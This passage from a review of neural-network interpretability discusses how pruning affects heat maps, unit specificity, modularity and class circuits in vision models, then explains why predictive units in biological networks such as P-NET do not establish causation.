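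Other studies examine heat maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, checked how well the maps matched the outlines of objects. Pruning generally made the match worse, although light pruning improved both the match and the accuracy in two of the four networks. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) likewise reports that moderate pruning can help but heavy pruning makes the learned concepts less coherent. A heat map describes the whole network's response to one image, so a better map reveals little about individual units.

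Most pruned networks also undergo further training, which can itself change their units. Zhang therefore compared pruned vision transformers with one that received the same further training but no pruning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model's units separated classes with an average score of 0.853. Further training alone lowered this to 0.773, while pruning 70% of the weights before the further training gave 0.791. The further training was therefore responsible for making the units less specific, but without this control, pruning would have seemed to be the cause.

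The weights in Zhang's networks formed more clearly separated groups of units than the same weights did after random shuffling, and pruning increased this difference. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found similar groups in small networks made of dense layers. But in Zhang's tests the circuits for individual classes did not get smaller, unlike those in Gao and colleagues' language models, which were sparse during training. Weights can therefore be more clearly grouped than chance would produce without making the network's decisions simpler.

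Zhang's restoration experiment comes closest to testing a predicted effect. Removing 70% of the weights without further training reduced accuracy on photographs of American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the missing weights within the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The alligator circuit clearly matters for recognizing alligators, but at about 12,000 nodes it is far too large for anyone to read.

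### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A unit can be meaningful and predictive without representing a cause. The anion gap helps reveal antifreeze poisoning because the body turns antifreeze into acids that widen the gap. The gap is a sign of those acids and does no harm itself. If removing the anion-gap unit made a network's predictions worse, we would learn that the network relies on the gap, but not what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's gap.

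In biological data, a unit can predict a disease for several reasons. Le and colleagues' gut-microbe units predict Crohn's disease, but the disease or its treatment may have changed the microbes. Inherited variants don't have this problem, because a disease can't change them. But a variant can still predict a disease without causing it if patients and healthy people differ in ancestry, or if it lies close to a harmful variant and is inherited with it. In a pathway unit, one of the 28 genes could account for the whole effect, and the disease might have nothing to do with the pathway.

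Evidence for a cause has to come from changing something outside the network. In P-NET, for example, the unit for the gene *MDM4* combines three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, amplified or deleted. The unit's importance remained high after Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled diagnoses, and experiments in the original P-NET publication also support the gene's role in prostate cancer. All three inputs describe one gene, which researchers can alter directly in the laboratory. For a unit that combines several genes, they would have to alter the genes separately and together to test whether the combination matters as the weights suggest.
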